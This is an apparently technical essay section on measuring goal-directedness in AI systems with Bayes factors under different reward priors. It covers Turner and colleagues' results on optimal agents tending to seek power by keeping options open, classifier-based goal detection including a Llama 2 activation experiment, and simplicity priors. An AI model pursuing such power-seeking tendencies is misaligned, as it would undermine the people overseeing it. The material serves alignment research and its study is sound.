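The effect already appears with two decisions. A system starts at a fork, where going left ends at outcome L. Going right leads to a second fork, where the system chooses between outcomes A and B. There are four policies, because a policy specifies a choice at the second fork even for a system that goes left. (The figures for this tree are original calculations.)

Suppose only the outcomes have rewards, which the observer draws independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is best with probability 1/3. Going right and choosing A is optimal when A is best, so this policy has probability 1/3 and a Bayes factor of $4 \times 1/3 = 4/3$. A policy that goes left but would choose A at the second fork is optimal when L is best and A beats B. This has probability 1/6, so the Bayes factor is 2/3.

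Suppose the observer instead draws a separate reward between −1 and 1 for each of the four transitions, with no discounting. Going left earns $\ell$, and going right earns $r + \max(a,b)$. Left is better with probability $35/96$, or about 0.365, which gives the right-hand column below.

| Policy | Rewards on outcomes | Rewards on transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then A | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Right, then B | 1.33 | 1.27 |
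| Left (A at the second fork) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Left (B at the second fork) | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Both priors treat rewards as independent and uniform, but they give different results because they attach rewards to different things, and "uniform" has no definite meaning until the observer chooses what those things are. When rewards are attached to transitions, the rewards for the first move add noise that reduces the advantage of having two options on the right.

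Discounting dilutes it further. With transition rewards and a discount factor $\gamma$, a policy that goes left has a Bayes factor of

$$1 - \frac{\gamma}{3} + \frac{\gamma^2}{16}$$

This value is 0.75 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.85 at $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0$ it is 1, because only the next reward affects the system's choice, so the side with more options has no advantage.

Even without discounting, one tree provides very little evidence. A system that is optimal for a goal drawn from the outcome prior gets an average Bayes factor of only 1.11. An observer would typically need about 53 separate trees, with fresh rewards in each, to reach odds of 20 to 1.

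A system that wants L and pursues it perfectly goes left, which favours random choice over goal-directedness by 3 to 2. If the right-hand side leads to $n$ outcomes instead of two, policies that go right have a Bayes factor of $2n/(n+1)$ and policies that go left have $2/(n+1)$. With ten outcomes on the right, the system that wants L has a Bayes factor of 0.18, which favours random choice by more than 5 to 1.

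### Why keeping options open looks goal-directed

Any prior that treats the three outcomes interchangeably, not just the uniform one, gives going right a probability of two-thirds. Three different rewards can be assigned to L, A and B in six orders, all equally likely under such a prior, and the highest reward lands on the right in four of them.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If the part of an environment that one action opens up contains a copy of the part that another opens up, at least as many reward functions favour the first action as the second. They describe the resulting tendency to keep options available as power-seeking. In one of their toy environments, for any given set of rewards, at least half of the ways of reassigning them make it optimal to avoid a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers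 Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that share to at least three-quarters. It also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions on states would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

When rewards are assumed independent, keeping options open therefore shifts the Bayes factor towards goal-directed behaviour, and giving them up shifts it towards random behaviour. A player who deliberately steered Pac-Man into the nearest ghost would look random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions depend on prior beliefs, since entering the terminal state is optimal under a prior concentrated on rewards for that state.

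What the rewards are attached to can also change the result much more than it does in the tree. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a system that can either stay or switch in each of two rooms. If rewards depend only on the room, always switching is optimal only when the two rooms have exactly the same reward, which has zero volume. Extending their example to all four policies, and to a separate reward for each move with $\gamma$ close to 1, gives these Bayes factors:

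| Policy | Rewards on rooms | Rewards on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Settle in room 1 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Settle in room 2 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1.17 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 |

Always staying scores 0 because a system in the worse room would do better to leave. The row for switching is more troubling, because an observer who attaches rewards to rooms rules out in advance that a guard patrolling between them could be pursuing a goal. If the observer attaches rewards to moves instead, the same patrol is weak evidence of a goal.

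### Xu and Rivera's three samplers

Xu and Rivera built their measure of goal-directedness on these induced probabilities. They compare three procedures for generating a policy. Uniform policy sampling represents random behaviour. Uniform reward sampling represents goal-directed behaviour and gives every transition an independent reward between −1 and 1. Uniform sparsity sampling gives rewards to only some transitions, on the idea that a reward function with fewer entries is simpler.

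Dividing a policy's probability under one of these procedures by its probability under another gives a possible score. Using uniform reward sampling for the first and uniform policy sampling for the second gives the Bayes factor calculated above, except that Xu and Rivera also allow for mistakes. In the tree, a 10% chance of reversing each choice would lower the higher score from 1.33 to 1.27.

Calculating such ratios directly is impractical in larger environments, partly because a tiny change in the rewards can change which policy is optimal. If two routes to the same prize are equally good, adding even a slight reward to one makes the other suboptimal. Xu and Rivera therefore estimate the ratios with a classifier.

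Xu and Rivera ran their main tests in small random environments with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic result, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that left the state unchanged. Each environment allows $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic policies. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments, solved half of them for a random reward, and assigned random policies to the other half. They then tried logistic regression and a small neural network as classifiers, with several descriptions of each policy as input.

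The most useful feature was the number of self-loops in the policy, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, and then how long the system takes to enter a repeating loop. More self-loops suggested a random policy, while more reachable states suggested a goal-directed one. Combining features improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and the neural network did little better than logistic regression.

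The two rooms show why counting self-loops works so well. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average. An optimal system rarely stays put in several different states, because with a discount factor of 0.9, moving to a better state usually yields more discounted reward than staying.

Xu and Rivera take the link with reachable states and self-loops as a sign that their measure captures goal-directedness, since Turner and colleagues associate the same features with power-seeking. This support is weaker than it seems, because policies generated from independent rewards tend to keep options open whatever the system is like, and a classifier trained to recognise those policies will learn to detect this. The result confirms that the classifier works, but doesn't show whether real goals resemble independent draws.

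A classifier that receives only a few counts also can't estimate the Bayes factor of an individual policy. At best, it estimates the average Bayes factor over all policies with the same counts. Two policies with one self-loop each could get the same score even if one was optimal for a thousand times as many rewards as the other.

The classifiers failed to separate sparse from dense rewards in these environments. Xu and Rivera conclude that their features and classifiers were inadequate, but the sampling procedure probably contributed. They chose the number of rewarded transitions uniformly between one and the total, so on average about half of the transitions had a reward, and many of the "sparse" reward functions were not very sparse.

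They also argue loosely that short-sighted policies should get low scores. This argument can be made more exact when every transition has its own independent reward. A system that maximises only its next reward is then equally likely to prefer any action in a given state, so its policy has the same distribution as a random one. Its Bayes factor therefore averages 1 whatever prior the observer uses. Even if the system pursues its goal perfectly, an observer cannot tell this from its policy alone.

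### Environments without structure

Xu and Rivera found their task harder in environments where each action could lead to any state, with randomly chosen probabilities. They drew 10,000 reward functions and solved for the optimal policy of each. The most common policy appeared only one to three times. They describe the distribution of optimal policies as roughly uniform, and making the rewards sparser did not make it less uniform. Environments with randomly chosen deterministic transitions gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

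When every action spreads the system across many states, all actions lead to similar futures, and the immediate reward mostly decides which one is best. The system should then behave almost as if it were short-sighted, with a policy close to random. Lazzati and Metelli prove a related result for optimal systems. If every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely, uniform rewards give each deterministic policy the same volume on average. This is because swapping the consequences of the actions that any two policies choose turns one policy into the other. The result does not hold for softmax choice.

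An average over environments can still hide large differences within each one, and 10,000 samples are too few to detect them. If all of the about one million possible policies were equally likely, the most common one would usually appear twice in the sample. If a tenth of the policies instead shared all the probability equally, each of those would have a Bayes factor of 10 and the rest would have 0. By an original calculation, the most common policy would then usually appear three times, still within the range that Xu and Rivera observed. Their result rules out a few policies being dominant, but an individual policy could still provide strong evidence.

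### The Taxi game and Llama 2

Xu and Rivera next tried Taxi, a simple game in which a cab collects a passenger and delivers them to a destination. It has 500 states and six actions, too many for the earlier approach, so they trained policies on random rewards by trial and error. They trained 50 policies with dense rewards on states and 50 with rewards on only 1% of states. A graph neural network, which takes the layout of the environment into account, learned to tell the two groups apart.

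The more important question was whether it had learned to recognise goals. Xu and Rivera tested this with policies from outside the training set, and they call the results inconclusive:

- Policies trained on the game's own reward, which is fairly sparse, looked like products of dense rewards. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a cab can deliver its passenger only once, whereas the randomly rewarded policies could return to a rewarding state again and again.
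- They changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the cab got stuck in loops. The scores hardly moved, although the policies had become much worse at the game.
- Making policies leave states where they had previously stayed put raised their scores above those of the original policies, which surprised the researchers.

Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to how often a policy stays put. This feature worked best in the small environments and separates the training groups well. But a policy can keep moving without heading toward a goal, so the feature is a poor test for goals outside those groups.

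Xu and Rivera's final experiment, from 2024, used Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the model had seven billion parameters and did nothing like the long tasks that current AI agents carry out. They fine-tuned copies of the model on school mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token, or word fragment, in a text, and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They then ran a classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text.

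The classifier also worked on copies trained with a different set of mathematics problems. It rated the one-token models as most sparsely trained, then the ten-token models, then the fully trained ones. Its accuracy exceeded 70% for dense training. About 66% of the time, it labelled as sparse a model trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons between whole answers.

The experiment provides little evidence about goals. A loss on a few tokens is only loosely analogous to a reward in a few states, and nobody calculated how likely either kind of training was to produce a given policy. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may have picked up side effects of fine-tuning. They tested it on only one type of model, so the result may not hold for others.

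### Equal weight on policies

Lazzati and Metelli encountered the induced prior while trying to predict how an expert would behave in a new environment by averaging over all the rewards that could explain its observed behaviour. They prove that the usual prior, uniform between −1 and 1 for every reward, makes some behaviours more likely than others, for both optimal and softmax systems.

Their counterexample for optimal systems is almost the same as the tree. In state 1 the system can stay or move to state 2, where it remains permanently and chooses between two actions. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the one-off reward for moving hardly matters, so the system is in effect choosing among three permanent outcomes. The rewards that make it optimal to stay in state 1, with a particular choice in state 2, have a volume of 8/3 out of 16, or one-sixth of the total. An even split among the four policies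 would give each a quarter, so the Bayes factor is again 2/3.

Under softmax choice, a prior that is flat on each reward favours weak preferences even with one state and two actions, because the difference between two independent uniform rewards is more likely to be small than large. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards that produce a 50–50 policy have a volume of 2, while those that produce a policy of one-third and two-thirds have a volume of about 1.31. The prior also excludes strong preferences, because the two rewards can't differ by more than 2, so no system under this prior takes either action more than about 88% of the time.

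The correction spreads the prior evenly over a different set of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli limit the total value the system can obtain and the value it loses by choosing a worse action, rather than the rewards themselves. With suitable limits, every deterministic policy has exactly the same volume. The set depends on the environment and on whether the system is optimal or softmax, so they present the prior as a mathematical tool and do not claim that experts' rewards follow it.

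Giving every deterministic policy the same probability under the reward-driven hypothesis makes sense for predicting an expert's behaviour, but it would make a test for goals useless because every Bayes factor would be 1. Lazzati and Metelli remove uneven probabilities across policies as bias, but that unevenness is the only source of evidence in Xu and Rivera's measure. A reward prior for testing goals has to favour some policies over others, and the observer has to be willing to defend the choice of policies it favours.

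For softmax systems, the corrected prior again makes the Bayes factor depend on the prior's width. In the two-action example, the prior is uniform on the reward difference $d$ between $-C$ and $C$, where the user sets $C$. For 15 first actions in 20 choices, the Bayes factor is about $9/C$ once $C$ is at least 3. Setting $C$ to $1/(1-\gamma)$, one of the values Lazzati and Metelli suggest, gives a Bayes factor of 0.90 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.09 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This change in the discount factor reduces the Bayes factor tenfold, even though the discount factor has no effect on behaviour in this example.

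Observing the system in a second environment may not solve this problem. Lazzati and Metelli note that their prior may not stay even across behaviours in the new environment, but the average reward inferred from the first environment is not very informative. For an optimal expert, this average assigns 1 to each action the expert took and 0 to the alternatives, and a reward of this form can be made to fit any deterministic policy. In one simulation, an expert moved right across a grid and stopped. When the researchers reversed the effects of the arrow actions, planning with the average reward mostly reproduced the expert's original actions where possible. A system with a simple habit might also repeat those actions, so predicting them correctly would not be much evidence of a goal.

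### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that any such measure could be objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. Among behavioural approaches, it mainly criticises the 2024 paper *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It also criticises Xu and Rivera.

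Several of their examples involve a mouse that may or may not want cheese. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese may wander just like one that doesn't. The same happens if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. A Bayes factor handles these cases reasonably well. If an indifferent mouse chooses at random, the factor is 1, as with a constant reward, and the observer rightly learns nothing. However, a factor of 1 doesn't prove that the mouse has no goal.

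Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. They argue that there is no general way to distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

An observer who only wants to know whether there is a goal doesn't have to choose between the two versions if they predict the same behaviour. When their predictions differ, an experiment can sometimes separate them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes such tests with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that steered through small grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still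 picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key, so reaching the goal square explains most of its behaviour but not all.

However, experiments don't remove the problem from the prior. Suppose B in the tree is a plate of cheese, and the observer lists ten kinds of cheese on it as separate outcomes with independent rewards. The right-hand side now has 11 outcomes instead of two, and the Bayes factor for going left falls from 0.67 to 0.17, even though the system and its behaviour haven't changed. The observer could avoid this by giving similar cheeses similar rewards, but would then have to decide how similar they are, and the rewards would no longer be independent.

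Another objection is that the calculations in this section assume an environment with fixed rules, so they don't cover environments with more than one agent. If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and a mouse that walks away might be bluffing. Rajcic and Søgaard show that allowing the mice to influence each other quickly makes the problem too large to solve. This limits where the method applies but doesn't affect results for a single agent.

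Their criticism of Xu and Rivera focuses on the Llama 2 experiment. They classify the approach as mechanistic, meaning it looks for goals inside the system, and object that different systems may represent the same goal in completely different ways. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify the task from a network's raw weights. It did no better than chance.

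This result is a useful warning, but goals are especially hard to find in raw weights. Xu and Rivera used activations instead. The study of GPT-OSS-20B did too, and it recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The objection also doesn't apply to the definition, because the ratio of a policy's probabilities under two samplers depends only on behaviour. It would be the same for two systems that acted alike but worked differently inside.

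Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses this point to defend the measures, arguing that a measure makes interpretation explicit by tying it to particular candidate objectives. Before observing the system, researchers who use independent rewards can be even more explicit by publishing the Bayes factors that their prior implies for a few simple policies. Readers who see that a patrolling guard scores 0, or that ten kinds of cheese count as ten separate goals, can object to the prior before it has affected any result.

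## Sparse rewards and short descriptions as rival ideas of simplicity

An observer who lists ten kinds of cheese as ten independent goals assumes that none is simpler than another. Most people would guess "it wants the cheese" long before "it wants to step on exactly these 17 tiles". Xu and Rivera built a preference for simpler goals into one of their priors to keep convoluted rewards from explaining everything. They call a reward function simple if only a few states or transitions carry a reward, while other researchers call it simple if a short program can compute it. The two definitions can give different results for the same behaviour. Figures below without a named source are original calculations.

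### Counting rewards and counting bits

Suppose an environment has $N$ transitions. Xu and Rivera's sparse prior generates a reward function by picking a number $k$, choosing $k$ transitions at random, giving each an independent reward between −1 and 1, and setting the rest to zero. Each set of $k$ transitions then has probability $1/\binom{N}{k}$.

A spike-and-slab prior decides separately for each transition. The reward is exactly zero with probability $1-q$ (the spike), and otherwise comes from a wide distribution $f$ (the slab):

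$$p(r) = (1-q)\,\delta_0(r) + q\,f(r)$$

Here $\delta_0$ puts all its weight on zero. The number of rewarded transitions varies from draw to draw, with an average of $qN$.

The Laplace prior, one of Ramachandran and Amir's suggestions, has density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|r|/b}$. It peaks at zero, but only about 10% of its probability lies within $0.1b$ of zero, and a draw from it almost never contains an exact zero. It is known for sparsity because the best-fitting rewards under it often contain zeros. A Bayes factor averages over the whole prior, so it reflects little of that sparsity.

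A description-length prior gives a reward function the weight

$$p(R) \propto 2^{-\ell(R)}$$

where $\ell(R)$ is its length in bits in a chosen language. Each extra bit halves the weight. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

A sparse prior corresponds to a language that can only list rewards one by one. In an environment with ten states and four actions, $N = 40$, so identifying one rewarded transition takes $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits, and identifying five takes $\log_2 658{,}008 \approx 19.3$ bits. With another 8 bits for each reward's value, the totals are 13.3 bits for one reward and 59.3 bits for five, while a full list of 40 values takes 320 bits.

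Each one-reward function therefore gets about 70 trillion times the weight of each five-reward function. But there are about 70 trillion times as many five-reward functions, so the two groups have equal weight in total. The observer still has to choose the probabilities of different values of $k$, and these determine how strongly a sparse prior favours sparsity.

### Dense but short, sparse but long

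A richer language can describe rules as well as lists. For example, if each of the ten states has one action that does nothing, the rule "reward every move that changes the state" rewards 30 of the 40 transitions, so it counts as complicated under a sparse prior. Listing the rewarded transitions takes 29.7 bits, not counting the reward values. But the rule can be stated in one short sentence, whose length doesn't depend on the number of transitions.

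A reward on one arbitrary transition among that trillion is as sparse as a non-zero reward can be, but specifying it takes about 40 bits. A shorter description exists only if the transition has some special property that the language can express, such as being the exit. Many familiar goals, like the rule, have short descriptions but aren't sparse. For example, the definition of checkmate is short but covers an enormous number of chess positions.

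The two rooms from the previous section show that sparsity can change which behaviour looks most goal-directed. In each room, the system can stay or switch, and each of the four possible moves has its own reward. In the sparse version, one randomly chosen move gets a reward between −1 and 1, and the other three get zero. When options are equally good, the system picks among them at random.

| Policy | Independent rewards on all moves | One rewarded move |
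|---|---|---|
| Settle in room 1 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Settle in room 2 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Always switch | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0.5 |

If moving from room 1 to room 2 earns a positive reward, the system has to go back before it can collect the reward again, so it keeps switching rooms. The same is true if the reward is for moving from room 2 to room 1. A negative reward only makes the system avoid one move, and the resulting ties spread evenly over the four policies. The guard's patrolling is now the best evidence of a goal, and settling down is no evidence. Xu and Rivera's score comparing sparse with dense rewards is 1.29 for patrolling and 0.71 for settling.

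Sparsity also depends on what the observer counts. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time, as when an agent explores, becomes thirsty, heads for water and then goes home. One of their priors favours rewards with few switches, or times when the reward function changes. A reward that is non-zero everywhere but never changes has no switches, so it is as simple as possible under this prior. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval until no unchanging reward can explain the policy throughout it, and then starting another. They prove that this always finds the minimum number of switches in polynomial time.

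Their other prior favours rewards built from few features. Each feature is a fixed pattern, such as "at home" or "at the water", with a weight that can change over time. If each column of a matrix contains the rewards at one time step, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard approximation. The two priors can differ as much as lists and rules do. In one test, the weights on two features drifted at each of 50 time steps, so the reward needed only two features but switched 49 times.

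In that test, the reward recovered with the feature prior predicted behaviour in a grid with new barriers almost as well as the true reward did, and better than the rewards from two earlier methods. The test suited the method, though, because the researchers had built the true reward from two features.

When the reward switched five times, Shehab and colleagues recovered all five switches from the exact policy or from 8 million recorded trajectories. They found an average of 3.5 switches from one million trajectories and 1.1 from 200,000. With less data, more policies are compatible with the record, and some of them have simpler explanations. The method selects the simplest reward that fits instead of averaging over rewards, so it doesn't produce a Bayes factor. An observer could turn the preference for fewer switches into a prior by giving every time step a fixed chance of a switch. At 10%,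 each extra switch divides the prior weight by 9, so a reward with five switches gets about 1/6,600 of the weight of a reward with one switch.

### Three codes for the tree

The tree with three outcomes shows how the choice of language affects the evidence. Going left leads to L, and going right leads to a second fork between A and B. Suppose exactly one outcome has a reward, and the system pursues it perfectly. If the target is A, the system must go right and choose A. If the target is L, it goes left and its choice at the second fork doesn't matter, so the two policies that go left split $P(L)$ equally. With four policies, the Bayes factor is $4P(A)$ for reaching A, $4P(B)$ for reaching B and $2P(L)$ for each policy that goes left.

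The table compares equal weights with two codes. The first encodes L as 0, A as 10 and B as 11, and the second encodes A as 0, B as 10 and L as 11.

| Policy | Equal weights | L takes one bit | A takes one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then A | 4/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, then B | 4/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Left (A at the second fork) | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Left (B at the second fork) | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

Equal weights give the same result as dense independent rewards on the outcomes, because in both cases each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Making the reward sparse does not change this result.

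The code that gives L one bit is a natural choice, but it removes the evidence entirely. It names each outcome by the turns that lead there, with 0 for the first option at a fork and 1 for the other. In any tree of two-way forks, this code gives an outcome $d$ turns from the start a weight of $2^{-d}$. A random policy also reaches that outcome with probability $2^{-d}$, so goal-directed and random systems are equally likely to reach it, and every Bayes factor is 1.

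The code that gives A one bit would suit an observer who has often seen animals look for food at A. Under this code, reaching A is evidence of a goal, reaching B is not evidence either way, and going left is evidence of random choice. A system that pursues L perfectly therefore scores 2/3, 1 or 1/2, depending on the code.

### Constant rewards and impossible policies

Both kinds of simplicity favour rewards that are the same everywhere. Under a spike-and-slab prior with $N = 40$ and $q = 1/40$, the expected number of rewarded transitions is one, but the probability of having none is $(39/40)^{40}$, or about 36%. "Zero everywhere" is also one of the shortest programs in any ordinary language. If it takes three bits, a description-length prior gives it at least one eighth of the weight.

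Suppose a constant reward has weight $w$, an indifferent system chooses at random, and the rest of the prior gives a Bayes factor of $G$. The full prior then gives

$$BF = w + (1-w)G$$

With $w = 0.36$, a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of a goal falls to about 640, a small change. A factor of 1/1,000 rises to about 0.36, so very strong evidence for randomness almost disappears. The general lower bound in an earlier section implies this. Xu and Rivera avoid exactly constant rewards by starting $k$ at 1.

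In a large environment with softmax choice, a non-constant reward isn't enough to make behaviour near the observer distinguishable from random choice, because most sparse rewards are far from where the observer is watching. For example, in a long corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$, a system 100 steps from a prize of 1 moves towards it with probability 0.50001.

Exactly optimal choice has the opposite problem. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million policies. If only one transition has a positive reward, the size of the reward doesn't affect which policy is optimal, so there are only 40 goals. If each goal has one optimal policy, at most 40 policies are possible under the reward-driven hypothesis. Their Bayes factors average at least 26,000, and every other policy has a Bayes factor of 0. A system that pursues its goal perfectly except in one rarely visited state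 would therefore count as certainly random.

Allowing for mistakes removes these zeros. Suppose the system takes the best action in each state with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. A policy that is optimal for one of the 40 goals then has a Bayes factor of about 9,100, provided no other goal on the list fits nearly as well. One wrong choice reduces this to about 340, and two reduce it to about 13.

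Ties between equally good routes also spread the weight over more policies. Xu and Rivera wanted to avoid having many policies perform almost equally well in the Taxi game, so they gave the unrewarded states tiny random rewards instead of zero. If the system always chooses optimally, such a prior acts like a dense one wherever the large rewards make several actions equally good.

### What changing the language can do

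The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a given language. This length can change with the language, but the invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant $c$ such that the two lengths differ by at most $c$ bits for every object. The difference is bounded because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the object.

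Switching languages therefore multiplies or divides the weight of each goal by at most $2^c$. The marginal likelihood changes by at most the same factor, and so does the Bayes factor against random choice. If the evidence keeps growing as the record gets longer, it eventually exceeds any fixed constant.

The theorem is much less reassuring for short records. A goal that predicts a choice between two actions perfectly gains one bit on random choice, so 20 choices provide at most 20 bits. If the goal takes $\ell$ bits to describe and no other goal fits, then after $n$ such choices

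$$BF = 2^{\,n-\ell}$$

After $n = 20$ choices, a goal that takes 15 bits to describe has a Bayes factor of 32, which is strong evidence for the goal. In a language where the same goal takes 25 bits, the factor is 1/32, which is equally strong evidence for random choice. After 200 choices, the factors are $2^{185}$ and $2^{175}$, and the difference between them has no practical importance.

A real interpreter usually takes hundreds or thousands of bits. With four actions, each move provides at most two bits of evidence, so a constant of 1,000 bits could cancel the evidence from 500 perfect moves. For any shorter record, the theorem allows two observers with different languages to reach opposite conclusions.

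Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language that describes one explanation with the single character 0 and gives all the others extremely long descriptions. A "reasonable" language presumably excludes such tricks, but defining one is a long-standing open problem. In practice, the observer has to decide which concepts get short names. For example, a language with a word for "cheese" favours different goals from one that only has coordinates.

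### Every computable goal

Orseau and colleagues used four goals in their experiments, but they also describe a version that includes every computable reward function. A reward function $u$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is its length on a reference machine. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed predicting any sequence by averaging over programs weighted by length. The rival device hypothesis can use the same weights for computable input-output rules.

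Such a prior is attractive because, if a program with a description of $\ell$ bits predicts the system well, the average over all programs predicts at most $\ell$ bits worse, however long the record. But the prior cannot be computed exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will finish.

It also makes agents and devices almost impossible to tell apart. As an earlier section explained, a device program can contain a planner and a goal, which limits the Bayes factor for an agent to about $2^c$, where $c$ is the length of the planner. The reverse substitution works as well. For any deterministic device, there is a reward function that pays 1 for doing what the device would do and 0 for anything else. If this takes $c'$ extra bits to write, and agents choose optimally, then

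$$2^{-c'} \;\lesssim\; BF \;\lesssim\; 2^{c}$$

Past a certain point, a longer record of behaviour cannot strengthen the case for either hypothesis, because each contains a copy of everything in the other, with a slightly longer description.

Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this equivalence with Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length. A device that contains a planner is then penalised for all the time its planning takes. But the agent hypothesis assumes optimal planning without any such penalty, which creates a new imbalance. A device can then be penalised more than a reward function that merely copies it, and everything may look like an agent.

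Their correction is to penalise goals more heavily, for example by using $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$. Suppose the shortest mechanical description of some behaviour takes 100 bits, and ignore running time. A reward function that copies the device might take 110 bits. It trails the device by only 10 bits with ordinary weights, but by 120 with the correction. A real goal of 30 bits still beats the device by 40 bits after the correction. A goal of 60 bits wins by 40 bits without the correction but loses by 20 with it. The correction therefore requires a goal to be less than half as long as the mechanical description, with some allowance for the device's running time.

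The factor of 2 depends on the choice of weights, which Xu and Rivera write more generally as $2^{-\lambda\ell(u)}$. On the tree, with the code that gives A one bit and the weights rescaled to sum to 1, the Bayes factor for reaching A is 1.33 at $\lambda = 0$, 2 at $\lambda = 1$ and 2.67 at $\lambda = 2$. Larger values of $\lambda$ also move weight towards constant rewards if the prior includes them. The observer has to choose $\lambda$, just as they had to choose the prior's width in the earlier examples.

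### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, takes a different approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Instead of averaging over goals, her measure looks for a goal that is much simpler than any policy able to pursue it as well as the system does. Xu and Rivera spell out the definition, which can be shortened to

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{u,M}\,\bigl[\,L_{u,M}(\pi) - K(u,M)\,\bigr]$$

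Here $u$ is a utility function, which scores whole histories, and $M$ is a computer whose programs define the system's assumed beliefs about its environment. The calculation has three steps:

1. For a given $u$ and $M$, find the shortest policy that is expected to do at least as well as the observed policy $\pi$. Its length in bits is $L_{u,M}(\pi)$.
2. Subtract the number of bits needed to describe $u$ and $M$.
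3. Take the largest result over all choices of $u$ and $M$.

If a goal and its beliefs take 50 bits, and no policy shorter than 1,000 bits does as well as the observed one, the score is at least 950. If a 60-bit policy does just as well, that goal contributes only 10.

This deals with both rewards that cause trouble for a Bayes factor. Under a constant reward, every policy does equally well, including the shortest, so $\pi$ gets no credit. A reward for doing exactly what $\pi$ does takes about as many bits to describe as $\pi$ itself, so the difference is close to zero. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the reference language changes the score by at most a constant. AIXI, an idealised agent that plans optimally over all computable environments, gets an infinite score because no computable policy can match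 it.

Random policies are a useful test because they have long descriptions but don't serve any simple goal. Xu and Rivera report that random policies score close to zero. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents this only as a conjecture, though a plausible one.

The measure ignores computing time, so it gives odd results for agents that a short program can specify. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game is short, because it needs only the rules and a simple search procedure, but no real computer could finish the search. A policy's score can't be much higher than the length of its shortest program, so perfect chess gets a low score. Kosoy expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts computing resources.

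Computing the score also requires the whole policy, not just a record of some moves. The score compares that policy with the shortest policy of equal quality, which is a harder baseline to beat than random choice. A system that always moves right could look strongly goal-directed compared with random choice, but its score must be low because its own description is so short.

### Separating the goal from the planner

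Kosoy's measure takes it for granted that the system tries to maximise its utility. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when an observer has to infer this too. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where the planner $p$ turns the reward $R$ into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ completely and wants the simplest pair that produces it. Three peculiar pairs always do:

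- A planner that follows $\pi$ whatever the reward, combined with a reward of zero.
- A planner that maximises the immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 otherwise.
- A planner that minimises the immediate reward, combined with the negative of that reward.

All three peculiar pairs are nearly as short as any explanation can be. A pair that produces $\pi$ contains enough information to reconstruct it, so it can't be much shorter than $\pi$, and each of these pairs is only a few bits longer. If $(p, R)$ explains the behaviour, so does $-R$ combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Changing both signs adds few bits, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's reward from its opposite.

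In an example from the paper, Alice has a very strong poker hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite rewards. An observer could settle the question by looking at the procedure inside Alice's head, provided they could tell what its parts meant.

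Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than the peculiar ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy alone isn't enough to tell which parts of such behaviour are mistakes, and that people from different cultures judge this differently.

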